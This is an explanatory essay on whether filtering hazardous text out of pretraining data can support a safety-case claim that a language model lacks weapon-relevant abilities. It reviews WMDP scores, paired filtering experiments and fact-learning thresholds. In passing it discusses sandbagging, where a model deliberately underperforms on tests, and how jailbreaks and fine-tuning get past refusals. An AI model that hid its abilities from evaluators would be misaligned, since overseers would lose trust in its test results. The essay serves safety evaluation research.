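# Can Filtering Pretraining Data Show That an AI Model Lacks a Dangerous Capability?

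## The inability argument and what data filtering is meant to add

Data filtering means removing text on chosen subjects from the data used to train an AI model, in this case a large language model. These models learn to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and in the process they gain a working knowledge of many subjects, including French, tax law and organic chemistry. Some of what they learn could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers who remove the relevant text before training hope to produce a model that cannot give this help. Most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026).

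Filtering has respectable support as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI and its risks, lists it as effective against some undesired capabilities but hard to do well, because it is expensive, filters make mistakes, web text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful depends on context. A developer might also use the absence of the filtered text to support the much stronger claim that the model cannot help with a weapon at all, whoever asks and however they go about it. Engineers in other industries have a format for claims of this kind.

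### Safety cases and the claim of inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a developer could follow every design rule without ever asking whether the whole system was safe. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. Because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe,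 the developer has to show that a filtered model isn't dangerous.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), he might be in jail (control), he might simply not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety and we have reason to believe her (deference). For AI, a control argument relies on monitoring and restricted access, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the model's good behaviour. An inability argument can rely on neither, because it has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model's parameters for anyone to download and every restriction were removed.

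The standard inability argument begins with a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker. The team lists the routes by which a user, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing stopped them. Testing the harmful act itself would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any model capable of the real act should also be able to do. For a bioweapon, Clymer and colleagues give the example of scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a comparatively small amount of text, here demonstrations of the proxy task done correctly. If the model still fails the task, they conclude that it could not follow the corresponding route.

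The argument relies on fine-tuning because it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One success proves that the model can do a task, whereas a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor. But Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand well when fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do. The demonstrations may be too few or too alike, or they may show one way of doing the task when the model would have managed another. The argument also assumes that the model will not pick up the ability after release, and that the red team was roughly as inventive as the people it stands in for. To allow for these uncertainties, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, in which the developer also tests easier versions of the task and is reassured only if the model fails those too.

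An inability argument depends on several linked claims, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down until it reaches something testable. It splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and the conventional ones into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model would raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the template substitutes the narrower claim that the model stays below set thresholds on two collections of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In these challenges, the player has to find a string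 of characters hidden in a target system.

Every such step rests on a side-claim that can be false. The list of risk models may be incomplete, or the challenges may not resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues call the ways a claim can fail despite its evidence "defeaters", and they include some of them in the template. The general worry is under-elicitation, where tests draw out less than the model can do. A more specific worry is that a state may fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws better than anything the evaluators had, and so get more out of it than the tests did. The claim about the model's abilities ultimately rests on test results, and the content of the training data plays no part in supporting it.

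### Where a filter acts

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict text from a very broad corpus. Next comes midtraining, or annealing, a shorter stage with a higher share of instructive and specialised text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining and 50 billion for annealing. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests.

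Most familiar safeguards are applied in post-training, which Rathi and Radford argue is too late. They say pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training only makes them usable. Training a model to refuse therefore leaves the underlying ability in place, and users can reach it with jailbreaks (prompts devised to get around the refusal) or a little fine-tuning. Unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose something it has already learned, is meant to remove the ability itself. But Rathi and Radford read the literature as showing that a few steps of hostile fine-tuning undo current methods.

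Filtering happens before any of this and acts on the text, usually one document at a time. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, a program first checks each document against a list of keywords. Documents with two or more hits go to a classifier, a small model used to determine whether the text is really about the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens, either by hiding them from the model being trained or by keeping it from learning to predict them, so the rest of the document can stay.

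Each training stage has its own data, so each needs its own filter. Midtraining is a particular concern because developers could carefully filter the pretraining corpus and then reintroduce the material they removed through a small, dense set of scientific papers.

### What the usual test measures

Much of the evidence on filtering relies on a single benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built it from several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. Because a public test of weapon-making knowledge would itself help people make weapons, they sorted knowledge by how hazardous it is and wrote questions about the middle levels. These cover precursors, neighbours and components of truly dangerous knowledge, but exclude that knowledge itself,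 as well as the general textbook knowledge that a model should keep. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. An inability argument relies on low scores alone, and it holds only if a model that doesn't know the neighbouring material covered by the proxy questions also doesn't know the hazardous material itself. The biology questions also test only factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a real biological threat may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or operating tools.

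Li and colleagues built the benchmark with unlearning in mind and were unenthusiastic about filtering. They wrote that users could add the hazardous knowledge back by fine-tuning the model.

### Two grounds for the same claim

A developer can now give two reasons for claiming that a model cannot help: it failed the tests, and its training text never contained the material. Test results are evidence about how the model behaves, while filtering, if it worked, would explain why the model cannot help.

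Filtering is appealing partly because it offers a cause for the model's inability that does not depend on refusals. A jailbreak works when the model has the knowledge it refuses to share, so it cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. The same reasoning applies to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a model cannot conceal what it never learned. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as a hypothetical problem in 2024, but tests alone handle it poorly.

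Knowing a cause for an inability also makes failed tests easier to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of tests misses a real ability one time in five and never detects an ability the model lacks. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a failure should lower her estimate to about 17%. If she starts at 10% because she knows the developer removed the relevant text, the same failure should lower it to about 2%.

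This is a large gain, but it depends on two conditions. The 10% must fairly reflect what the filter did, and the test must not miss the same subjects as the filter. The second condition is a real concern in this field. O'Brien and colleagues drew their keywords from a set of documents that belongs to WMDP, then tested their models with WMDP questions. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in a safety case, a hazardous subject missing from WMDP could get past the filter and also go untested.

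Filtering could also give developers a way to keep using inability arguments as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expect these arguments to stop being usable in the long run, because models that keep improving will eventually cross any threshold of danger. A filtered model could be an exception if it grew stronger in general but stayed ignorant in one domain. Buhl and colleagues mention filtering only in passing, as a safeguard that a developer might build in while drafting the safety case. Clymer and colleagues discuss filtering and unlearning in an appendix, as a form of control rather than inability. In the approach they describe, developers erase dangerous facts, keep checking whether the model has relearned them, and erase them again if it has. They rate this argument as moderately strong at best, because many harmful strategies do not depend on any particular fact.

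Knowing a fact, having a skill and being disposed to comply are different things, and filtering affects some much more than others. A fact is specific, and a model learns it mostly from the documents that state it. A model learns a skill, such as debugging a program or planning an experiment, from material spread across the whole corpus, nearly all of it harmless. A disposition is a tendency to use facts and skills in a certain way, for instance to comply with harmful requests or refuse them. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering suits knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, but not propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Clymer and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the skills behind some strategies, such as persuasion, without damaging a model's general reasoning.

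If that is right, the argument from filtering seems to suit biology better than hacking. Capture-the-flag challenges reward skill with code, which every developer wants a model to have. But some cyberattacks are impossible without specific facts about the target's operating system, and an inability argument needs only one missing ingredient, provided that the harm requires it and neither the model nor its user can get it another way.

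### The six conditions

For filtering to support an inability argument, then, six things have to be true.

1. *Definition.* The developer can mark off the hazardous domain, so that the filter has a target and nothing essential lies outside it.
2. *Removal.* The filter took out enough of the material at every stage of training.
3. *No inference.* The text that remained does not let the model work the material out for itself.
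4. *Durability.* Later training does not cheaply restore what the filter removed.
5. *No supply.* A user or a search tool cannot close the gap simply by putting the material in front of the model.
6. *Measurement.* The tests would have revealed the ability if it had been there.

Success on one condition does not make up for failure on another. If a developer does very well on removal but fails on supply, the model will have no hazardous knowledge of its own, and it can still help anyone who gives it the right papers.

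The problem of defining which knowledge to filter is easy to overlook, because researchers can simply choose a definition for an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address this problem and used performance on WMDP as their target. A developer releasing a product cannot settle the question that way. Much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning a vaccine researcher and an attacker want the same paper, so there will be ambiguous cases on both sides of any line the developer draws.

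Fine-tuning on dangerous text or access to a search tool could supply the knowledge that filtering removed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can forbid such fine-tuning and disconnect the search tool, and it may be wise to do both. But a safety case that relies on those measures is a control argument, because it depends on restricting how the model is used rather than on the model being unable to cause harm. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, cannot enforce such measures, so the claim of inability has to hold without them.

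## Models pretrained with and without the hazardous documents

The most direct way to learn what a filter does is to pretrain the same model twice, once on the full text and once on the filtered text, and compare the results. Few researchers can afford this, because each comparison takes at least two full pretraining runs. Two groups published such comparisons for hazardous science in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, released a long paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. A group at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a shorter account. In both studies, filtering lowered the models' scores on hazardous subjects. How much this supports an inability argument depends on what the scores measure, which is hard to determine.

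### Two models and one difference

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. The models had the same architecture and training settings and differed only in their data, so any difference in their scores that is too large to be noise comes from the data. The pretraining corpus held about 410 million English web documents. Because filtering leaves less text, the team trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through what remained, so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens.

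The team also had to make sure the unfiltered model had some hazardous knowledge for the filter to prevent. They put more scientific text than usual into the annealing stage, where about 30% of the tokens came from academic papers, Wikipedia and similar sources. They trained only until the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The models are therefore weak for their size. On the full set of questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.79%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model that is only slightly larger, scored 72.43%.

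The filter started from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as proxy material. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out technical terms from each paper and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of these terms was a candidate for removal. These candidates made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

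The "strong filter" deleted all of these candidates. The "weak filter" did the same in the pretraining data, but in the annealing data it passed them to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier rejected 4.96% of the annealing documents, and the rest of the candidates stayed in. The 8.42% figure is therefore for the keyword list alone. Even when the team used the classifier at both stages, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

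The keyword list caught 98% of the proxy material in a held-out set of labelled documents, but once that set included ordinary web pages, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier also made mistakes, removing a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

Nobody measured the filter's accuracy on the real training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have taken a huge amount of work. O'Brien and colleagues inferred that the filter had caught enough of the hazardous documents because the models later did badly on the biology tests. That inference is fair in an experiment but would be circular in a safety case, where the filter is supposed to be a separate reason to believe the tests.

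### The scores

O'Brien and colleagues used two biology tests, both drawn from WMDP, and four general benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it chooses a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives the scores in per cent. Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

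| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Classifier at both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
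| Classifier in pretraining only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |

Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology and virology, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's apparent seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably too large, because elsewhere the paper gives the baseline's score as 51.87%, which would shrink the gain to about two points. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that they could remove so much harmless text with so little loss in performance, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

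On the biology tests, every filtered model did worse than the baseline, by six to nine points on multiple choice and by about ten to twelve on the cloze test. These differences are large compared with the standard error of a single score (the typical size of its random error), which is about 1.6 points for the 868 multiple-choice questions and 1.4 for the 1,076 cloze questions. The differences among the filters are much less certain. The weak filter beat the strong one on multiple choice but lost to it on the cloze test, and with only one released model per setting, we can't tell how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

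In its summary of the work, EleutherAI describes the best filters as pushing WMDP biology scores down to "near-random chance", which is true only of the cloze test. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored 34 to 37%, around ten points above chance and far outside the margin of error, so by that test they know something about the subject.

### Passing a biology test without the biology

As in many multiple-choice tests, the right answers in WMDP can often be guessed from their form. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. On the full question set, the models with the strong and weak filters scored lower than that, at 39.91% and 41.16%. The unfiltered baseline scored only about seven points higher than the longest-option rule.

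To reduce the problem, the team gave three larger models the four answer options for each question without the question itself. Random guessing would average 25%, but the models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. All three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the team removed those and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. The multiple-choice column in the table shows scores on this subset.

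The subset is better, but a model can still guess some of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three guessers, got 54.67% of 1,273 questions right, or about 696, from the answer options alone. Removing the 405 questions that all three got right leaves 868, of which Llama guessed 291 correctly, or 33.5%. The other two guessed about 29% and 27% correctly. The filtered models, which did see the questions, scored 34 to 37%, about ten points above chance. Those ten points could be leftover knowledge, or they could mostly be skill at spotting the likely option. Llama 3.3 is about ten times their size and probably guesses better, so the comparison doesn't show which. Giving the filtered models the options alone would be an easy check.

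The deleted questions also test some knowledge of biology. On those 405, the baseline scored 73.33%, the weakly filtered model 56.79% and the strongly filtered model 49.14%. The strong filter therefore lowered the score by 24 points, compared with fewer than nine on the robust subset. Filtering out virology papers should have made little difference if models were picking the right option only by its length and style. Presumably it helps to know which option sounds like something a virologist would write. Some of what O'Brien and colleagues set aside as shortcuts may therefore be a vague familiarity with the subject, which the filter also reduced.

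The cloze test removes the options altogether. A program runs the model four times on each question, each time adding a different candidate answer, and records how probable the model finds the words of that answer. The score of an answer is

(1/L) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word L)],

where L is the answer's length in tokens and each probability takes the question and the preceding words into account. Dividing by L keeps long answers from losing simply because they contain more words. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those where an answer is "all of the above", and kept 1,076.

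A model taking the cloze test cannot compare the options or eliminate implausible ones, which probably explains why the filtered models fell to chance. But the cloze test is also worse at detecting knowledge that a model does have. It measures how likely the model finds the question-writer's exact words, and a model that has learned the fact may assign more probability to different words. The cloze test can therefore hide a difference in knowledge that is obvious on the robust subset. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.63% on the robust subset and 46.28% on the cloze test. Gemma-3 4B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, beat the unfiltered baseline by about nine points on the robust subset but scored practically the same on the cloze test, 36.15% against 36.34%.

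The multiple-choice test may thus overstate what a filtered model knows, while the cloze test may understate it. Understating is the dangerous mistake when arguing that a model lacks a capability, so the less favorable multiple-choice figure should get more weight than it does in the headline result.

O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the filter had lowered scores by removing exam-style text, which would leave the models bad at exams rather than ignorant of biology. They trained the baseline and the weak-filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training data, after applying the keyword list to the questions. Both models improved by about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points. The filtered models also still did worse than the baseline when the researchers put sixteen solved questions in the prompt, and when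 they optimised a string of characters to draw out correct answers.

The paper compares filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the target subject comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and against prompts with solved examples, while filtering did slightly better on the cloze test. Filtering therefore has no clear advantage on ordinary question-answering over a treatment applied after the model has learned the hazardous material. The case for filtering is that O'Brien and colleagues found it far more durable than circuit breaking when someone retrains the model.

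### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's pretraining data. Much of their work went into the classifier. They count six, which come down to five ideas:

- fine-tuning a small language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
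- prompting a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written description of what counts as harmful;
- comparing how well two models predict a document, one of which has specialised in hazardous text, and flagging the document if the specialist does much better;
- a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words;
- a count of names from a list of hazardous things.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. The researchers scored all the classifiers except the list of names by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged) and reaches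 1 when both are perfect. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The team instead used three filters: the small model alone, the small model plus the list of names, and a two-step filter combining the small model and Claude. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

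Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Claude, the classifier with the best grade, made the results worse. The two-step filter slightly raised scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones they used for grading. They also suspect that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from examples.

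The first explanation is plausible because every synthetic document was an AI model's answer to an exam question, so a classifier could get a high F1 by separating two kinds of exam answer. A web corpus is far more varied, with text such as forum arguments, patents and badly scanned theses. The ranking of the classifiers on test documents did not predict which filter would work, which should worry anyone who wants to cite a classifier's accuracy as evidence that hazardous text is gone.

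The small fine-tuned model on its own gave the best results. At the threshold that the team chose to highlight, it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points, and caused no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU or its science questions. The post describes this as a 33% reduction. On its face the fall is 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. The larger figure comes from first subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

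- unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- share that remains: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67, so about a third is gone

Subtracting chance is right because no filter can prevent lucky guesses. But the result is then sensitive to small errors, because the subtraction leaves a small number to divide by. If both scores were off by their full 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

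If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this measure, k was about 12% for the unfiltered model and about 8% for the filtered one. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can slow the early stages of learning a subject. Because even the unfiltered model had learned little, the experiment cannot show that a filtered model would still do poorly if its unfiltered counterpart did well.

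Shortcuts also make the three-point drop harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe no screening for guessable questions, and both of their models scored well below what the longest-answer rule gets on the biology part of WMDP. If models at this level are just beginning to learn how right answers tend to look, the filtered model could have lost three points because it was worse at guessing from those patterns. The team also used WMDP questions to evaluate both its classifiers and its models, so its results, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, don't cover subjects that WMDP leaves out.

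By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the baseline's margin over chance on the robust subset, and their weak filter removed 50%. On the cloze test, the weak filter removed 84% of the margin and the strong filter removed all of it. These filters look more effective than Anthropic's, but the models, corpora and question sets all differed, and Anthropic also aimed to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear material.

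### Why filtering toxic text gave different results

Around the same time, two other groups tried removing offensive or generally harmful text and concluded that this could make a model less safe.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored from 0 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). After pretraining, they taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the models then complied with almost no harmful requests. Next they fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics problems, because training unrelated to safety is known to weaken refusals. After this, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text with a score of 0.

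Adding material helped. The figure dropped to 33.6% when Maini and colleagues included harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten with explanations and context. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding texts that explain why certain behaviour is wrong brought it to 20.0%. They think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built WMDP, added toxic data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for its abusive content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But when the researchers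 steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity during text generation, those trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic output than those trained with none. This advantage shrank with larger amounts.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it represents many of them as overlapping directions. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns, the team found that the rarer a pattern was in the training data, the more its direction overlapped with others. If toxicity is rare in the training data, then pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from unrelated things. Results from the larger models are consistent with this explanation, as a simple classifier using the model's internal activity was about one percentage point better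 on average at recognising toxic text in the model trained on the most 4chan data.

To reconcile these findings with their own, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. They tested the idea by attacking two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered and one not, and the results fit the hypothesis. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers broke the filtered model almost as easily as the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained examples of compliance, the filtered model was considerably easier to break than the unfiltered one.

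It falls short of a real test, though, because the two lines of work differ in too many other ways. Maini and colleagues' models were a quarter the size of O'Brien and colleagues', and their strictest filter kept only the text with the lowest harm score, which is much less targeted than removing documents with two technical terms. Only Maini and colleagues' models had gone through refusal training, so only they had refusals to lose. A better test would start from one corpus, filter out hazardous science in one run and toxic text in another, give both models the same post-training, and measure how often each one complies and how often its answers are correct.

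Those last two measurements matter because the studies measured different things. Maini and colleagues measured how often a model complied with a request, while WMDP measures how often a model answers correctly. A model could easily become both more willing and more ignorant. That would weaken a safety case that relies on refusals but not one that relies on inability, because willingness doesn't make a model more dangerous if it can't do the task.

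Li and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that filtering doesn't work on dispositions. Before any steering, the model trained without 4chan data was the least toxic, so the choice of data did shape its default behaviour. But that model was not easy to control afterwards. This is a serious drawback for toxicity, because any fluent model can be made to write an insult and developers have to depend on control. For a harm that requires rare facts, a developer may not need the model to recognise the subject. The distinction between facts and dispositions is probably sound, but the evidence so far comes from separate experiments whose results happen to be consistent with it.

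### What a score near chance can establish

The strong filter's cloze score of 24.44% is the best result in any of these studies, but the filtered model could still know the answers to up to about 29 of the 1,076 questions, under the same assumptions about guessing as before and allowing for sampling error at the 95% level. For the weak filter, the limit is about 63. An average over a thousand questions is a good measure of how well a model knows a subject, but an attacker might need only a few particular facts, and a score at chance doesn't show which ones the model has kept.

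The cloze test also limits the result, because it measures how likely a model finds a fixed answer and doesn't let the model reason first. O'Brien and colleagues' models also had no formal training as assistants. A more capable model that can write several pages of reasoning before answering might do better than chance on questions whose answers it never read.

Multiple-choice scores can also rise without the model learning anything true. In the annealing stage, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. They expected scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that any text resembling biology, even nonsense, makes a model better at exploiting the form of the questions. They suspect a similar cause for another result. When they optimised small changes to the models' internal activity to produce right answers,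 the filtered models did surprisingly well on multiple choice but not on the cloze test. Anyone using these scores to measure danger has to allow for errors in both directions.

A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has knowledge that is hard to elicit. Comparing the filtered model with its baseline helps a great deal, because the two had the same architecture and took the same tests. A badly chosen prompt should hurt both, so the remaining difference in scores is good evidence that the filtered model learned less. Retraining is a further check, since hidden knowledge should come back quickly.

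But an inability argument depends on how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and a paired experiment mainly measures how much filtering reduced that knowledge. The two are easy to confuse in these experiments because the unfiltered models had so little of it that a moderate reduction took their scores most of the way to chance. Suppose filtering the training data of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct removed half of the model's margin over chance on the robust subset, as the weak filter did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has shown that the proportion would carry over, but if it did, the score would fall from 64.63% to about 45%, slightly above that of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered baseline.

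## What filters miss, and how the effect changes with model size

Suppose a corpus contains 500,000 hazardous documents and a filter has a recall of 95%. The filter would miss 25,000 of them, which would go into training. O'Brien and colleagues drew their whole keyword list from 15,231 labelled papers, so even a filter with high recall could leave more hazardous documents in the training data than the number of papers they needed to define the subject.

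In practice, recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many hazardous documents a corpus holds. Experts can check the documents that a filter removed, but they learn only how many of those were harmless. To estimate how many hazardous documents it missed, they have to label a random sample of the corpus, and hazardous text is rare. If a corpus of 410 million documents, the size O'Brien and colleagues used, held the 500,000 hazardous documents of the invented example, one document in 820 would be hazardous, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain about twelve. If the filter had caught all twelve, the experts could say with 95% confidence only that its recall was above 78%, which allows for 110,000 missed documents. To establish a recall of 95%, they would have to label about 48,000 documents and find no misses. For 99.9%, they would need to label about 2.5 million.

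Developers tend to test filters on hazardous documents that they collected or generated in advance, and these usually resemble the text that the filter's designers already had in mind. Anthropic's synthetic test documents poorly predicted which classifier would work. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline sent a document to the classifier only if it contained enough keywords from a list, and roughly 375 million pretraining documents contained too few. The pipeline therefore could not catch a document that discussed the subject in words missing from the list, however accurate the classifier was.

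A filter may also share blind spots with tests other than WMDP. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) acknowledges this risk, because the classifier that filtered medical text out of its corpus also sorted some of its test documents.

Counting documents also misses hazardous passages inside harmless ones. Rathi and Radford, who also filtered medical text, found that their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about 23% contained no medical words. More than half of the documents therefore contained medical words but would have passed a document filter. Radford's earlier work on GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, had shown that small amounts of text can matter. Researchers could get basic French from the model even though its training documents were in English, with only an occasional French phrase.

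### How often a fact must appear before a model learns it

Models don't learn everything in their training data, so some of the text a filter misses may be harmless. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested how much exposure a model needs to learn a fact. They wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Then they mixed the biographies with ordinary web text in different proportions, trained models on the mixtures, and checked whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Since the people don't exist, a model could only have learned the answers from the biographies.

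The models learned almost none of the biographies until these reached a threshold share of the training text, and then learned most of them. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model scored close to zero when biographies made up 30% of the text, and about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold, and a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

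Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the total prediction error most. Suppose the error on web text falls with capacity M as

error = C + A × M^(−α),

where A, C and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then reduces the error on web text by about αA × M^(−α−1). Storing a fact is worthwhile only if the fact comes up often enough to reduce the error by more than that, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

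1 / M^(α+1).

The web-text results implied an exponent of 1.28. When the team measured the threshold directly, they got 1.15.

A filter does not have to be perfect if it can push each hazardous fact below the threshold, but the threshold falls as models grow. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer. If a filter that misses 5% of the hazardous text is barely good enough for one model, a filter for a model ten times larger could miss no more than about 0.35%. This arithmetic assumes that models learn hazardous facts the same way they learn invented birthdays, and that hazardous text makes up the same share of both models' corpora.

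Some evidence suggests that real models follow the same pattern. Gu and colleagues tested three families of open-weight models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, on facts from Wikidata. They roughly estimated how often each fact appears online from the monthly views of related Wikipedia pages. Within each family, larger models generally knew about more obscure subjects, though the size of the effect differed between families. The sharp jump may be harder to see in real text, where facts differ in difficulty and each can have its own threshold.

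How often each fact is repeated matters more than how many documents the filter misses. Gu and colleagues threw away half of the biographies but kept the total share of biographical text the same, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. They also got models to learn about twenty times as many facts from real Wikipedia biographies by adding condensed versions that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. So a model might learn very little from 25,000 leftover papers on 25,000 different details, but a lot from a short table that dozens of websites had copied. Recall doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every missed document equally.

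### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to catch the passages that document filters miss. They chose to remove medical knowledge, while trying to preserve biology, because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

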